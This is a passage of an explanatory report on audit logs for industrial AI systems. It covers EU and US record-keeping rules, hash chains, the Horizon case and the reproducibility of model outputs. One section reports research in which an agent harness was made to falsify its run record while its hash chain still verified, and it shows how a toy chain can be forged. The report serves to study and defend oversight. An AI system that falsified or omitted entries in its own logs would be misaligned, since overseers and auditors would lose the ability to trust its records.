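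Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the amendment's recitals (its introductory notes), the exemption applies to the type and model. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a grid protection system in November 2027, it can still sell identical units in 2030 without meeting the new requirements. An auditor therefore cannot infer from the installation date that a system had to keep logs. She needs to know when the supplier sold the first unit of that model and whether the design has changed significantly since.

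### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision that a deployer made about them on the basis of a high-risk system in Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

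The right in Article 86 has little bearing on decisions about plant equipment. Nobody is the subject of a decision to defer an overhaul, and the article expressly excludes the critical-infrastructure systems in Annex III. A worker whose shifts depend on a high-risk scheduling system could use the right, but a household that loses power because of a grid model could not. The right seems to have no practical effect before 2 December 2027, because the rules that class these systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

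Article 86 does not require the deployer to write the explanation at the time of the decision. A firm could write it months later from whatever records it has, and the explanation might then describe what would have been sensible instead of what actually happened.

### Machinery

Machines with AI safety functions, such as a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near, used to fall under both the AI Act and the machinery rules. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where almost none of the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules through delegated acts (detailed rules it makes under powers in a law), which must apply by 2 August 2028.

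The requirements must reflect the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Article 12 on logging, and its articles on quality management, the provider's logs, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs. A factory that uses an AI-guarded press may therefore never have an EU duty to keep the press's logs, although its supplier will. Member states could fill this gap, since they may set their own rules to protect people who use machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says the change is meant to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that its real effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

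The move leaves pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres in Section A, so AI safety components in these products come under the Act itself from 2 August 2028 if an outside body has to assess the product. A gas compressor station can contain both of these kinds of equipment as well as the kind that moved, so the rules for its logs may differ from one cabinet to the next.

Until the delegated acts apply, the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) imposes its own record-keeping duties. It applies from 20 January 2027. Most of its requirements concern the design of the machine, so they bind the manufacturer.

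Section 1.1.9 of the regulation's Annex III covers protection against corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate damage to software and data. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easy to obtain at any time. It must also collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in its software, and of any modification of the software or its configuration. If the threshold at which a camera system reports a person is part of the configuration, the machine must collect evidence of any change to it.

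Section 1.2.1 requires a tracing log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. An investigator looking into an accident in 2031 should be able to find out which version was running if the last upload was in 2026 or later. The section does not require the log to record who approved the upload or why.

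The manufacturer must also prevent setting changes that could lead to a hazardous situation. A guarding system should therefore make it impossible to set an unsafe threshold, with the log serving only as a backup.

### What is a "safety related decision-making process"?

The Machinery Regulation sets a recording duty for machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and work with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems and keep it for one year after collection. Of all the duties in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, this one comes closest to requiring a record of how a system reached a particular result.

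The EU regulation's 38 definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in the factory, or it could cover any system whose behaviour came from training, even if the supplier froze the model before delivery. Most camera systems that guard machines are presumably frozen, because a safety function that changes by itself is hard to certify. The one-year duty would therefore apply to few of them under the narrower reading. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether the duty applies would be wise to record the data anyway.

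The regulation does not define the "decision-making process" either. Suppose a camera system checks 25 images a second for people near a robot. The smallest possible record would be a list of the times it stopped the robot. That seems too little, because it would show the results but not the process. It would also be useless after the worst kind of failure, in which the system does not detect a person and so does not stop the robot.

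A fuller record would contain the model version, the score for each image, the threshold and the signal sent to the robot. This fuller record seems to be the most sensible reading of the phrase. An investigator could then see that the score for a person in the image before the accident was 0.38, below the threshold of 0.40. At 100 bytes per image, a year of such entries would take up about 79 GB. The images themselves, at 1 MB each, would take up about 788 TB, so a manufacturer would have to keep only a selection, as the plant with the inspection cameras does.

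The wording does not support the most demanding reading, under which the records would include an explanation of why the model gave the image a score of 0.38, because it refers to "data on" the process. The regulation does mention reasons in its section on ergonomics, which says that, where relevant, a self-evolving machine should communicate "what it is going to do and why" to its operators in a form they can understand. But this concerns communication at the time, and the section doesn't require the machine to store the message.

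The machine must record the five-year log and the one-year data "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity of the machinery" with the regulation's Annex III to a national authority that has made a reasoned request. This clause gives no right of access to an injured worker, an insurer or the customer's own auditor.

It is less clear whether "exclusively" also forbids the factory from using the data for its own accident investigation. On one reading, the word restricts how the data may be used, which would protect workers from a safety camera that is also used for surveillance. On the other, it limits only what the manufacturer must provide for, and the factory may use the same data for other purposes if other laws allow it. The second reading fits better with rules about machine design, but no court has had to decide the point because the regulation does not yet apply. A factory that wants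 the data should secure access in the purchase contract.

### Drug manufacture

Drug makers have much older duties. Since 1997, Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations has required secure, computer-generated audit trails with time stamps for the electronic records it covers. The trail records when operators create, modify or delete a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. The firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record it belongs to. An electronically signed record must show the signer's name, the time of signing and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval.

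The corresponding EU text is the 2011 version of Annex 11 to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under it, firms should consider, based on a risk assessment, building in an audit trail of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions. They should also document the reason for each change or deletion and review the audit trails regularly.

Suppose a drug maker uses a model to inspect vials, and a technician raises the rejection threshold from 0.30 to 0.40. Under Annex 11, the firm should be able to show the old value, the new value, the time and a reason. The compressor firm, which has no comparable duty, may have only the new value. The drug maker's recorded reason may still be only "process optimisation", so the auditor has to check whether the reason is adequate as well as whether the field is filled.

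Under Annex 11, a firm should record why data were changed, which is different from recording why a batch was released. In the EU, a Qualified Person, a specialist with legal responsibility for the batch, certifies that it meets the requirements. The signature shows that she took responsibility, but not how much weight she gave to a model's prediction that the batch was sound.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence for consultation. The draft concerns models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that do not learn during use (static) and always give the same output for the same input (deterministic). Under the draft, generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications. In less critical ones, qualified staff must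 make sure the outputs are suitable.

The draft goes further than the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation in calling for records of what the model did. During testing, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to a classification, using feature attribution or heat maps where applicable. Staff should review these features before they approve the test results, for instance to check whether the model rejects vials because of cracks or because of reflections from a lamp. It is disputed whether feature attributions are reliable enough for this purpose.

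Where applicable, the system should also log the model's confidence in each test result, and the firm should consider having the system return "undecided" when confidence is very low. If the firm has tested the model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it should keep records of that person's review.

The draft requires attributions and confidence scores only for testing. A firm could follow it and have heat maps for all its test vials, but none for a vial that a hospital returned. The final text would have to extend these records to routine production for them to help with an individual decision. The draft as published is not binding.

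### Standards for logging

Article 12 of the AI Act leaves the content of logs open, so technical standards will largely determine it. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says that ISO/IEC 24970 provides common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use with a risk management system. An information model defines the kinds of event and the data that belong to each.

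*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as the technical foundation for its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1. The European standards bodies refer to the international standard, fit it into the legal framework and add an annex that maps the standard's clauses to the articles of the AI Act. This mapping can give a provider that follows the European standard a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Following ISO/IEC 24970 alone would not have this effect.

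In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final draft stage, the last vote before publication. The European standard was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft. A firm that buys a system now can use the international draft as a guide to the fields it should ask for, but it cannot yet cite a finished European standard as proof that its logs satisfy Article 12.

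Many firms may first face a logging requirement through ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems that outside bodies can certify firms against. One of its controls requires a firm to keep event logs at least while an AI system is in use, and to decide which other phases of the system's life to log. The control covers maintenance assistants as well as safety systems, but it applies only to firms that have adopted the standard, and they can exclude it if they justify doing so. The firm also chooses which events to log, so an auditor cannot tell from a certificate whether the logs contain thresholds or reviewers' names.

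### When a firm cannot or will not disclose its records

The rules above oblige firms to keep records, mostly for authorities. The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives injured people a way to obtain them. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a compensation claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets.

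If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut this presumption, but this is usually difficult without the records it withheld. For example, if a robot injures a technician and its maker refuses to hand over the camera system's scores, the technician no longer has to prove that the system was defective. She still has to prove her injury and, in general, that the defect caused it.

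The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a maker that lawfully deleted the logged scores after one year has not refused to disclose anything. But it has lost evidence that might have cleared it, and a court can still presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant. Claims can generally arise for ten years after a product goes on the market, so a maker has good reason to keep logs longer than the minimum.

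A maker faces a further risk if its machine never had the required logging function. The court also presumes a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the directive's recitals mention products that lack legally required means of logging.

The compressor firm could not use the directive to recover its repair costs, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The firm would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which is another reason to include access to logs in that contract.

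### Four systems compared

The duties for four typical systems differ considerably. In the table, the guarding system is assumed to be subject to the machinery rules, and the electricity component is assumed to be a new model with no exemption.

| System | Records the rules demand | Minimum retention | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance assistant without a safety function | None under the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation; event logs if the firm has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 and applies the control | None in these laws; the firm decides | No legal start date |
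| Vision system that guards a machine | Evidence of changes to software and configuration; versions of safety software; data on safety decisions if the system is self-evolving | Five years after an upload for the tracing log; one year after collection for decision data | 20 January 2027; further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in electricity supply | Automatic event logs; the provider's technical documentation | At least six months for logs; ten years for documentation | 2 December 2027 |
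| Model used in drug batch release | Audit trail of changes to electronic records; in the EU, also the reason for changes and deletions | EU batch records: one year after expiry or five years after certification, whichever is longer; US audit trails: as long as the record they belong to | In force |

### Do the rules ask for reasons?

These rules mostly require firms to keep traceable records of events, but seldom to record reasons. Uploads, configuration changes, approvals and signatures must each be recorded under at least one of the regimes. The exceptions mainly concern designs and changes. A provider of a high-risk system must explain its design choices, and a drug maker should give a reason when it changes data.

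Laws and standards much less often require a record of the reasons for an individual decision. The draft Annex 22 covers the model's reasons, but only in testing. The Machinery Regulation requires some machines to explain their planned actions to operators, but does not require the explanations to be stored. Article 86 entitles some people to an explanation, but excludes critical infrastructure. None of these provisions requires the shift manager in the compressor case to record why she approved the deferral.

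One argument for leaving such reasons out is that a manager who has to type a reason for each of 50 routine approvals a day will soon paste in the same sentence, which an auditor could mistake for evidence of thought. The argument is weaker for threshold changes, which are rare and can affect every machine in the plant. Writing a paragraph about each change would take little time, and Annex 11 shows that regulators can ask for it.

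No statute in this group requires the compressor firm to record the reasons for its decisions, so an auditor can report a missing justification as a nonconformity only if the firm's own rules require one. Otherwise, she can only recommend that the firm adopt such a rule.

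## How can an auditor tell that the records are complete and unaltered?

A firm usually writes and stores its own records, whether it keeps them by choice or because a law requires it. It may also have the most to lose from what they show. An auditor who receives the compressor file therefore has to check that the records are complete and unaltered before she draws conclusions about the deferral.

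### Four properties of a record

Suppose the log contains the entry "deferral approved by shift manager, 14:03:24". The entry is unaltered if nobody has changed it since the software wrote it. The log is complete if nothing is missing, such as an earlier recommendation to overhaul the compressor that somebody dismissed. The entry is correctly attributed if the manager pressed the button herself, rather than a colleague using her login. None of this guarantees that what the log records is true. For example, a loose sensor can produce a reading that doesn't match the casing's actual vibration, even if the software stores the sensor's signal accurately.

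In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make, and tests completeness and tamper-proofing separately. Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the records include every event).

Cryptography can show very firmly that nobody has altered a record. A digital signature also helps with attribution, because it shows that someone used a particular secret key. But under a shared login, the software signs for everyone with the same key, so the signature doesn't identify the person. To check that the records are complete and true, the auditor needs evidence from outside the log.

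### How a hash chain works

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. For each new entry, the software calculates a hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash, then stores the result with the new entry. Each hash therefore depends on all the entries before it.

A simplified example with three-digit hashes shows the effect. Each new hash is the last three digits of the number obtained by multiplying the previous hash by 7 and adding the number in the new entry. The chain starts from an agreed value of 500. The first entry, the threshold of 0.40, counts as 40, so the calculation is 500 × 7 + 40 = 3,540 and the hash is 540. The number in the second entry is 31, so the calculation is 540 × 7 + 31 = 3,811 and the hash is 811.

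Suppose someone changes the score from 0.31 to 0.21 after the breakdown, so that the deferral would have been correct under the old threshold too.

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the score becomes 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to 0.40 | 40 | 540 | 540 |
| Score of 0.31 | 31 | 811 | 801 |
| Approval after 14 seconds | 14 | 691 | 621 |
| Breakdown after nine days | 9 | 846 | 356 |

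If the forger changes only the score, the auditor calculates a hash of 801 where the log has 811. If he also changes that hash to 801, the next entry's stored hash of 691 no longer matches, because it was calculated from 811. To hide the change, he has to replace every hash from the forged entry to the end of the log.

The toy rule is too weak for real use because the forger could also change the approval time to 84 seconds. Then 801 × 7 + 84 = 5,691, which gives the original 691 again, so every later entry fits. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different content with the same hash.

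But a forger who controls the whole log can change the score and let the software recalculate all the later hashes, which takes seconds. The new chain, with 540, 801, 621 and 356, is as consistent as the original. The auditor can expose the forgery only if someone outside the firm's control, such as the insurer, received the original hash, 846, beforehand. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise argues that readers of an AI agent's log still have to trust the operator as long as the operator alone runs the log.

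Cutting entries off the end of the log is even easier. Removing the last entry from the toy log deletes the record of the breakdown but leaves a valid chain of three entries. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI-assisted genetic design in which a verifier can detect such cuts by checking the log against the latest hash and entry count, stored elsewhere. The system's release does not include this outside store, so a privileged administrator could still rewrite the log unnoticed.

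How often the firm sends out a hash also matters. If the insurer receives one every midnight, a forger has until midnight to rewrite the day's entries. A daily hash is enough for a deferral that someone questions months later, but after an accident at noon, somebody at the plant could spend twelve hours altering the morning's entries. The firm can easily shorten that time by sending a hash every few minutes, or immediately after any alarm.

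### From time-stamps to transparency logs

Hash chains come from work on dating documents. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes ways to certify when a digital file was created or last changed, given that people can edit digital media without leaving a trace. The aim was to make false dates infeasible even if a document's author conspired with the time-stamping service. In the linking method, the service chains together the hashes of the documents customers submit, so a backdated document would have to fit between two existing links.

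*The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports that a company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and printed its current hash in the *New York Times*. Anyone who wanted to rewrite Surety's chain would also have had to replace the newspapers in libraries.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect logs on a machine that an intruder may later take over. The logging software changes its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, while a trusted machine elsewhere keeps the starting key. An intruder who breaks in on Friday finds only the current key and cannot convincingly forge Thursday's entries. The method works well against intruders but does less for an auditor who doubts the firm itself, because a firm that runs both machines has all the keys.

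In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach designed a log that auditors can check without assuming its keeper is honest. Auditors repeatedly ask the keeper to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw earlier. With a plain hash chain, such a proof can require recalculating the hash of every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach used a tree of hashes instead, so the work grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. In their benchmarks, the system handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second.

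transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the tree with four records. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes those two results into a single "tree head". To prove that the first record belongs to the tree, the log's keeper needs to supply only two further hashes, that of the second record and the joint hash of the third and fourth. With about a million records, it takes 20. Public transparency logs use such trees for the certificates that vouch for websites. Outsiders keep copies of the tree heads and compare them, so the keeper would have trouble showing different versions of the log to different people.

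The compressor firm might want the tree for confidentiality. With it, the firm can prove to an insurer that the entry about K-201 was in the log on the day without showing the entries about other machines. It hardly needs the tree for speed, since one entry a minute comes to only 525,600 entries a year.

### AuditWeave, a hash chain for AI workflows

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a software library that combines a hash chain with links between the steps of an AI-assisted decision. The library records six types of event: sources, retrievals of source material, data transformations, model inferences, decisions, and attestations, in which a person signs off on an earlier event. Each event lists the events it depended on. For the compressor, an auditor could start from the manager's attestation and retrieve the summary, the score and the sensor data in order, along with a check of whether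 the chain is intact. The PROV standard supports the same kind of tracing but does not by itself show whether someone edited the graph.

Nakrani tested the chain by altering freshly made logs 2,000 times, with 500 trials each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events. Verification detected every alteration. He describes this as a check that the program works as designed, since the result follows from the mathematics. Recording took about 22 microseconds per event, and checking 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds, so speed is no reason for a plant not to use a chain.

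The tests have a gap concerning deletion. Nakrani explains that a deletion breaks the link to the preceding event and shifts the positions of later ones, but removing the newest events does neither. He acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recalculate the whole chain, and he leaves storing the latest hash externally to future work.

He also assumes that the software recorded events accurately. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They studied the harness, the program around a language-model agent that carries out the agent's tool calls and writes the record of the run. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its record in 28 runs. In half of them it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified all 28 times, because the false records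 had not changed since the harness wrote them.

### Looking for missing entries

The same gaps can arise without anyone meaning to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, as released. When the model sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected them and saved neither the model's reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this reason or for an invalid argument left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. A flaw that became known in 2025 had caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, to leave some of its file accesses out of the audit log.

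Sequence numbers are the simplest check for missing entries. If the log jumps from 4,117 to 4,119, the auditor asks for 4,118. The model's software should number each recommendation before sending it to the screen and the log. If the logging program instead numbers entries as it stores them, a recommendation that never reaches it gets no number and leaves no gap.

When events follow a timetable, an auditor can compare the number of log entries with the number expected. A system that makes one recommendation a minute makes 1,440 a day, so a log with 1,431 entries is missing nine. If all nine fall between 02:10 and 02:18, when the IT department was installing an update, the explanation is probably harmless. If they are scattered through the day and each follows a burst of high vibration, the auditor should suspect that the software fails on the readings that matter most, or that someone has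 removed entries.

If a log should have one entry per minute, a daily total of 1,440 does not prove that it is complete, because nine missing entries and nine duplicates would give the same total. The auditor should count distinct minutes instead of lines. If the log uses local time, it should have 1,380 entries on the day the clocks go forward and 1,500 on the day they go back.

Nobody can say in advance how many approvals or threshold changes a week should contain, so the auditor needs to check the log of these against independent records. Plants have many such records. The maintenance system shows which work orders moved, and stockroom records show who took out a set of bearings. The supplier of a hosted model sends an invoice that may state the number of calls. If the invoice lists 20,112 calls and the firm's log has 20,000, either the software retried 112 failed calls without logging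 them or something else used the account.

The auditor checks that each deferral in the log has a matching work order, and that each deferred overhaul in the work orders has an entry in the log. Only the second check can reveal an entry missing from the log. The two records also have to be independent. If the AI platform writes the deferrals into the maintenance system, an entry that it loses may be missing from both.

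An unlogged change of threshold can leave traces in the outputs. Suppose a score of 0.33 produced "overhaul" on Monday and a score of 0.34 on a similar machine produced "defer" on Thursday. If both machines should have had the same threshold, someone changed it in between, even if the change log doesn't show it. An auditor can detect a change this way only when scores fall in the affected range, and can't determine the exact threshold or who changed it from the scores alone.

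Dai and colleagues measured how much an independent record adds. They kept a second log, outside the harness's control, of what passed between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's own record. With rules they had fixed before any of these records existed, the comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In a separate set of 115 altered records, human readers who had only the harness's record recognised just 37% as altered, by majority vote, and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

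The experiments used programming tasks, and the researchers made the alterations themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to a plant. But the reason for the difference probably applies there too. A careful omission leaves a record that reads normally, and even an expert has nothing to compare it with. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. A plant that uses agents to open work orders or buy parts will therefore probably have to build the second log itself.

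Zhao points out that one well-documented exception is enough to refute the claim that a person approved every deferral in March. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved deferral, and a log written only by the software under audit can't provide it. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway lists four, even though the log's signatures and chain are valid. Because people share the agent's account, the gateway's record doesn't show whether the agent or a person sent the fourth email. The right finding is that the question remains open, and Zhao recommends that the auditor then name the record that would have answered it.

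### The Post Office and Horizon

One of the gravest known cases of misplaced trust in such records involved Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI. Fujitsu supplied it to the British Post Office, which rolled it out from 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, entered their sales and payments, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss. It demanded that sub-postmasters make up the money, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting based on Horizon's figures.

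Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Some went to prison, many lost their savings, and some took their own lives. By the end of September 2026, the compensation schemes had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people.

In a group action by 555 sub-postmasters, the High Court examined whether the Post Office's Horizon system was robust, whether its faults could cause shortfalls, and who could access branch data remotely, according to a summary published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the December 2019 ruling known as the Horizon Issues judgment, Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts on many occasions. He also found that the original version was not robust, and that its successor was better but still had a significant number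 of bugs. An appendix, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the faults and the years in which they occurred.

The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years. Some of the inserted transactions could look as if someone at the branch had entered them.

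A hash chain would have done little to help the sub-postmasters whose shortfalls came from bugs, because the balance was already wrong when Horizon wrote it, and the chain would have preserved that error. It could have helped detect remote changes if each branch had kept its own latest hash, but a transaction that Fujitsu added in the normal way under a branch's identity would have been a valid new link. The Post Office could have looked for evidence outside the ledger, for instance by checking a disputed payment against a bank's or customer's records.

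English law made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could rely on its evidence. According to Computer Weekly, that rule was replaced, on the Law Commission's recommendation, by a presumption that computers work correctly unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary. A defendant could in principle rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of Horizon's faults, and a sub-postmaster had only the screen and printouts at the branch.

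Appeals overturned some of the convictions, and in 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption. It was still in force in February 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment that would require prosecutors to give a reasonable demonstration that the software they rely on is reliable (Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). In that debate, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-time supporter of the sub-postmasters, argued that computer-derived evidence is hearsay. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

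A reform may not treat all plant records alike. According to EWI (2025), a body for expert witnesses, the ministry wants any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but to exclude data that a device merely captures or records. In a prosecution after a fatal accident at a plant, the change would cover the model's score of 0.31 but not a raw vibration reading. An average that a historian calculated from thousands of readings is harder to classify. Horizon also calculated its balances from recorded entries, so a court should be wary of treating such an average as a mere recording.

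### Who holds the logs?

Custody means controlling the records and being able to account for who has handled them. With a hosted model, the supplier and the firm each hold part of the records. If there is a mistake, the supplier may have an interest in attributing it to the operator, and the firm in attributing it to the model.

This division can help an auditor who obtains both logs. In one part of their study, Dai and colleagues compared their outside log with the model supplier's stored copy of every call, and the two matched byte for byte. Matching logs from parties with opposed interests are better evidence than either log alone. The firm and the supplier can strengthen this evidence by exchanging their latest hashes every day, so that each can detect if the other later rewrites its log.

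Zhao advises buyers to ask a supplier who writes each record and whether the buyer or its appointed auditor can obtain it. A firm can put the answers into the contract. The clause should specify the fields, the format and how quickly the supplier must deliver the records. It should also require the supplier to suspend routine deletion as soon as the firm reports an incident.

The compressor case shows why the retention period matters. The threshold was changed 30 days before the machine broke down. If the platform's supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, the entry that explains the deferral is lost on the day anyone first has a reason to look for it. The firm can avoid this by copying the supplier's log to its own storage every week. However, no contract lets the firm verify that the supplier logged everything, and a small plant may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms.

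Disputes over custody also arise with physical products. A manufacturer that holds the crash data from its product controls much of the evidence about that product. *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to trial in Florida in 2025, concerned a fatal crash in which the car's driver-assistance system had been in use. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding data that the car had recorded about the crash, and Tesla denied having done so deliberately.

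A factory can be in the same position with a leased robot or compressor that sends its logs only to the manufacturer. The factory should keep a local copy of the logs from the first day. After an accident, it should copy the controller's memory before anyone repairs or restarts the machine, ideally with the manufacturer's engineer present. If both parties then record and sign the copy's hash, neither can plausibly claim that the other changed the data after the accident.

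## Can the model be run again, and what does that show?

Even a complete and unaltered record shows only what the system returned on one occasion. If the firm still has the same version of the model, an auditor can re-run it on the recorded inputs and check whether it returns the same output. This is usually easy for the compressor's risk score but often not for the language model's summary.

### What an exact re-run needs

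To rerun the model, the auditor needs its weights, the prepared inputs it received, its settings, the same software, and hardware that does the arithmetic in the same way. If any of these differs, the rerun may produce a different output even when the recorded one is genuine.

Many industrial classifiers meet these conditions. The compressor's risk model takes a few dozen numbers and returns one, with no random step, and the firm can keep both the model file and the program that runs it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows a graphics processor (GPU) repeating a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and getting the same result to the last bit. A different chip or software version may give a slightly different value. If a newer chip returns 0.3100002 instead of 0.31, the system still recommends deferral, because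 the threshold is 0.40. The auditor should decide before the re-run how large a difference she will accept, and examine scores very close to the threshold more carefully.

### Why language models often return something else

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it scores every possible token, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most modern systems add random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each score and take the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same noise, so a firm that records the seed can repeat the random part.

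At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. The text can still change from run to run, because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two fours first, 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

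A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at each step and splits long sums into parts to save time. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the varying text of language models to changes in batch size, rather than to the parts finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, and its size depends on how busy the server is. The programs normally add in a fixed order for a given batch, but that order changes with the batch's size. The last digits behind the shift manager's summary could therefore depend on how many other customers were using the service then. The same can happen to an image classifier that runs on batches of varying size.

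These differences usually have no effect on the text. But when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues its answer from a different token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to a small language model one at a time and then again in batches of varying size. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for the first several hundred tokens, but after the first difference, most diverged almost at once.

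Sending requests one at a time doesn't remove every source of variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines servers that reuse stored calculations when a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one. This reuse changes how many tokens the server computes together, and it may well occur at a plant whose prompts all start with the same template.

### The Thinking Machines experiment and its fix

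Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

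Both birthplaces are correct, so if a re-run of the compressor summary differs from the stored text, the auditor has to check whether the recommendation, figures or warnings have changed, or only the phrasing.

The proposed fix makes the programs add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the fix. An improvement to one component cut that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than usual. The variation test used a single prompt and a single model, so the figure of 80 answers is weak evidence about other cases.

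Later work has tried to produce repeatable answers faster. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests slowed down by 56% when only one needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower programs. Their alternative lets the server generate text in the usual, faster way, then recalculates the recent tokens in blocks of fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last one that did. Only the requests that need repeatable answers require this extra computation, and the researchers name auditing as one use. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of the batches instead and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the original kind of fix. *Vosti* (2026) points out that repeatable arithmetic doesn't help if the server feeds it different inputs, so the scheduler and the cache of stored calculations also matter.

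A firm has to switch such a mode on before the decision. If it does so only after the breakdown, 100 re-runs will all produce the same summary, but that summary may still differ from the original, which came from a server in its ordinary mode.

### Checking the model without an exact match

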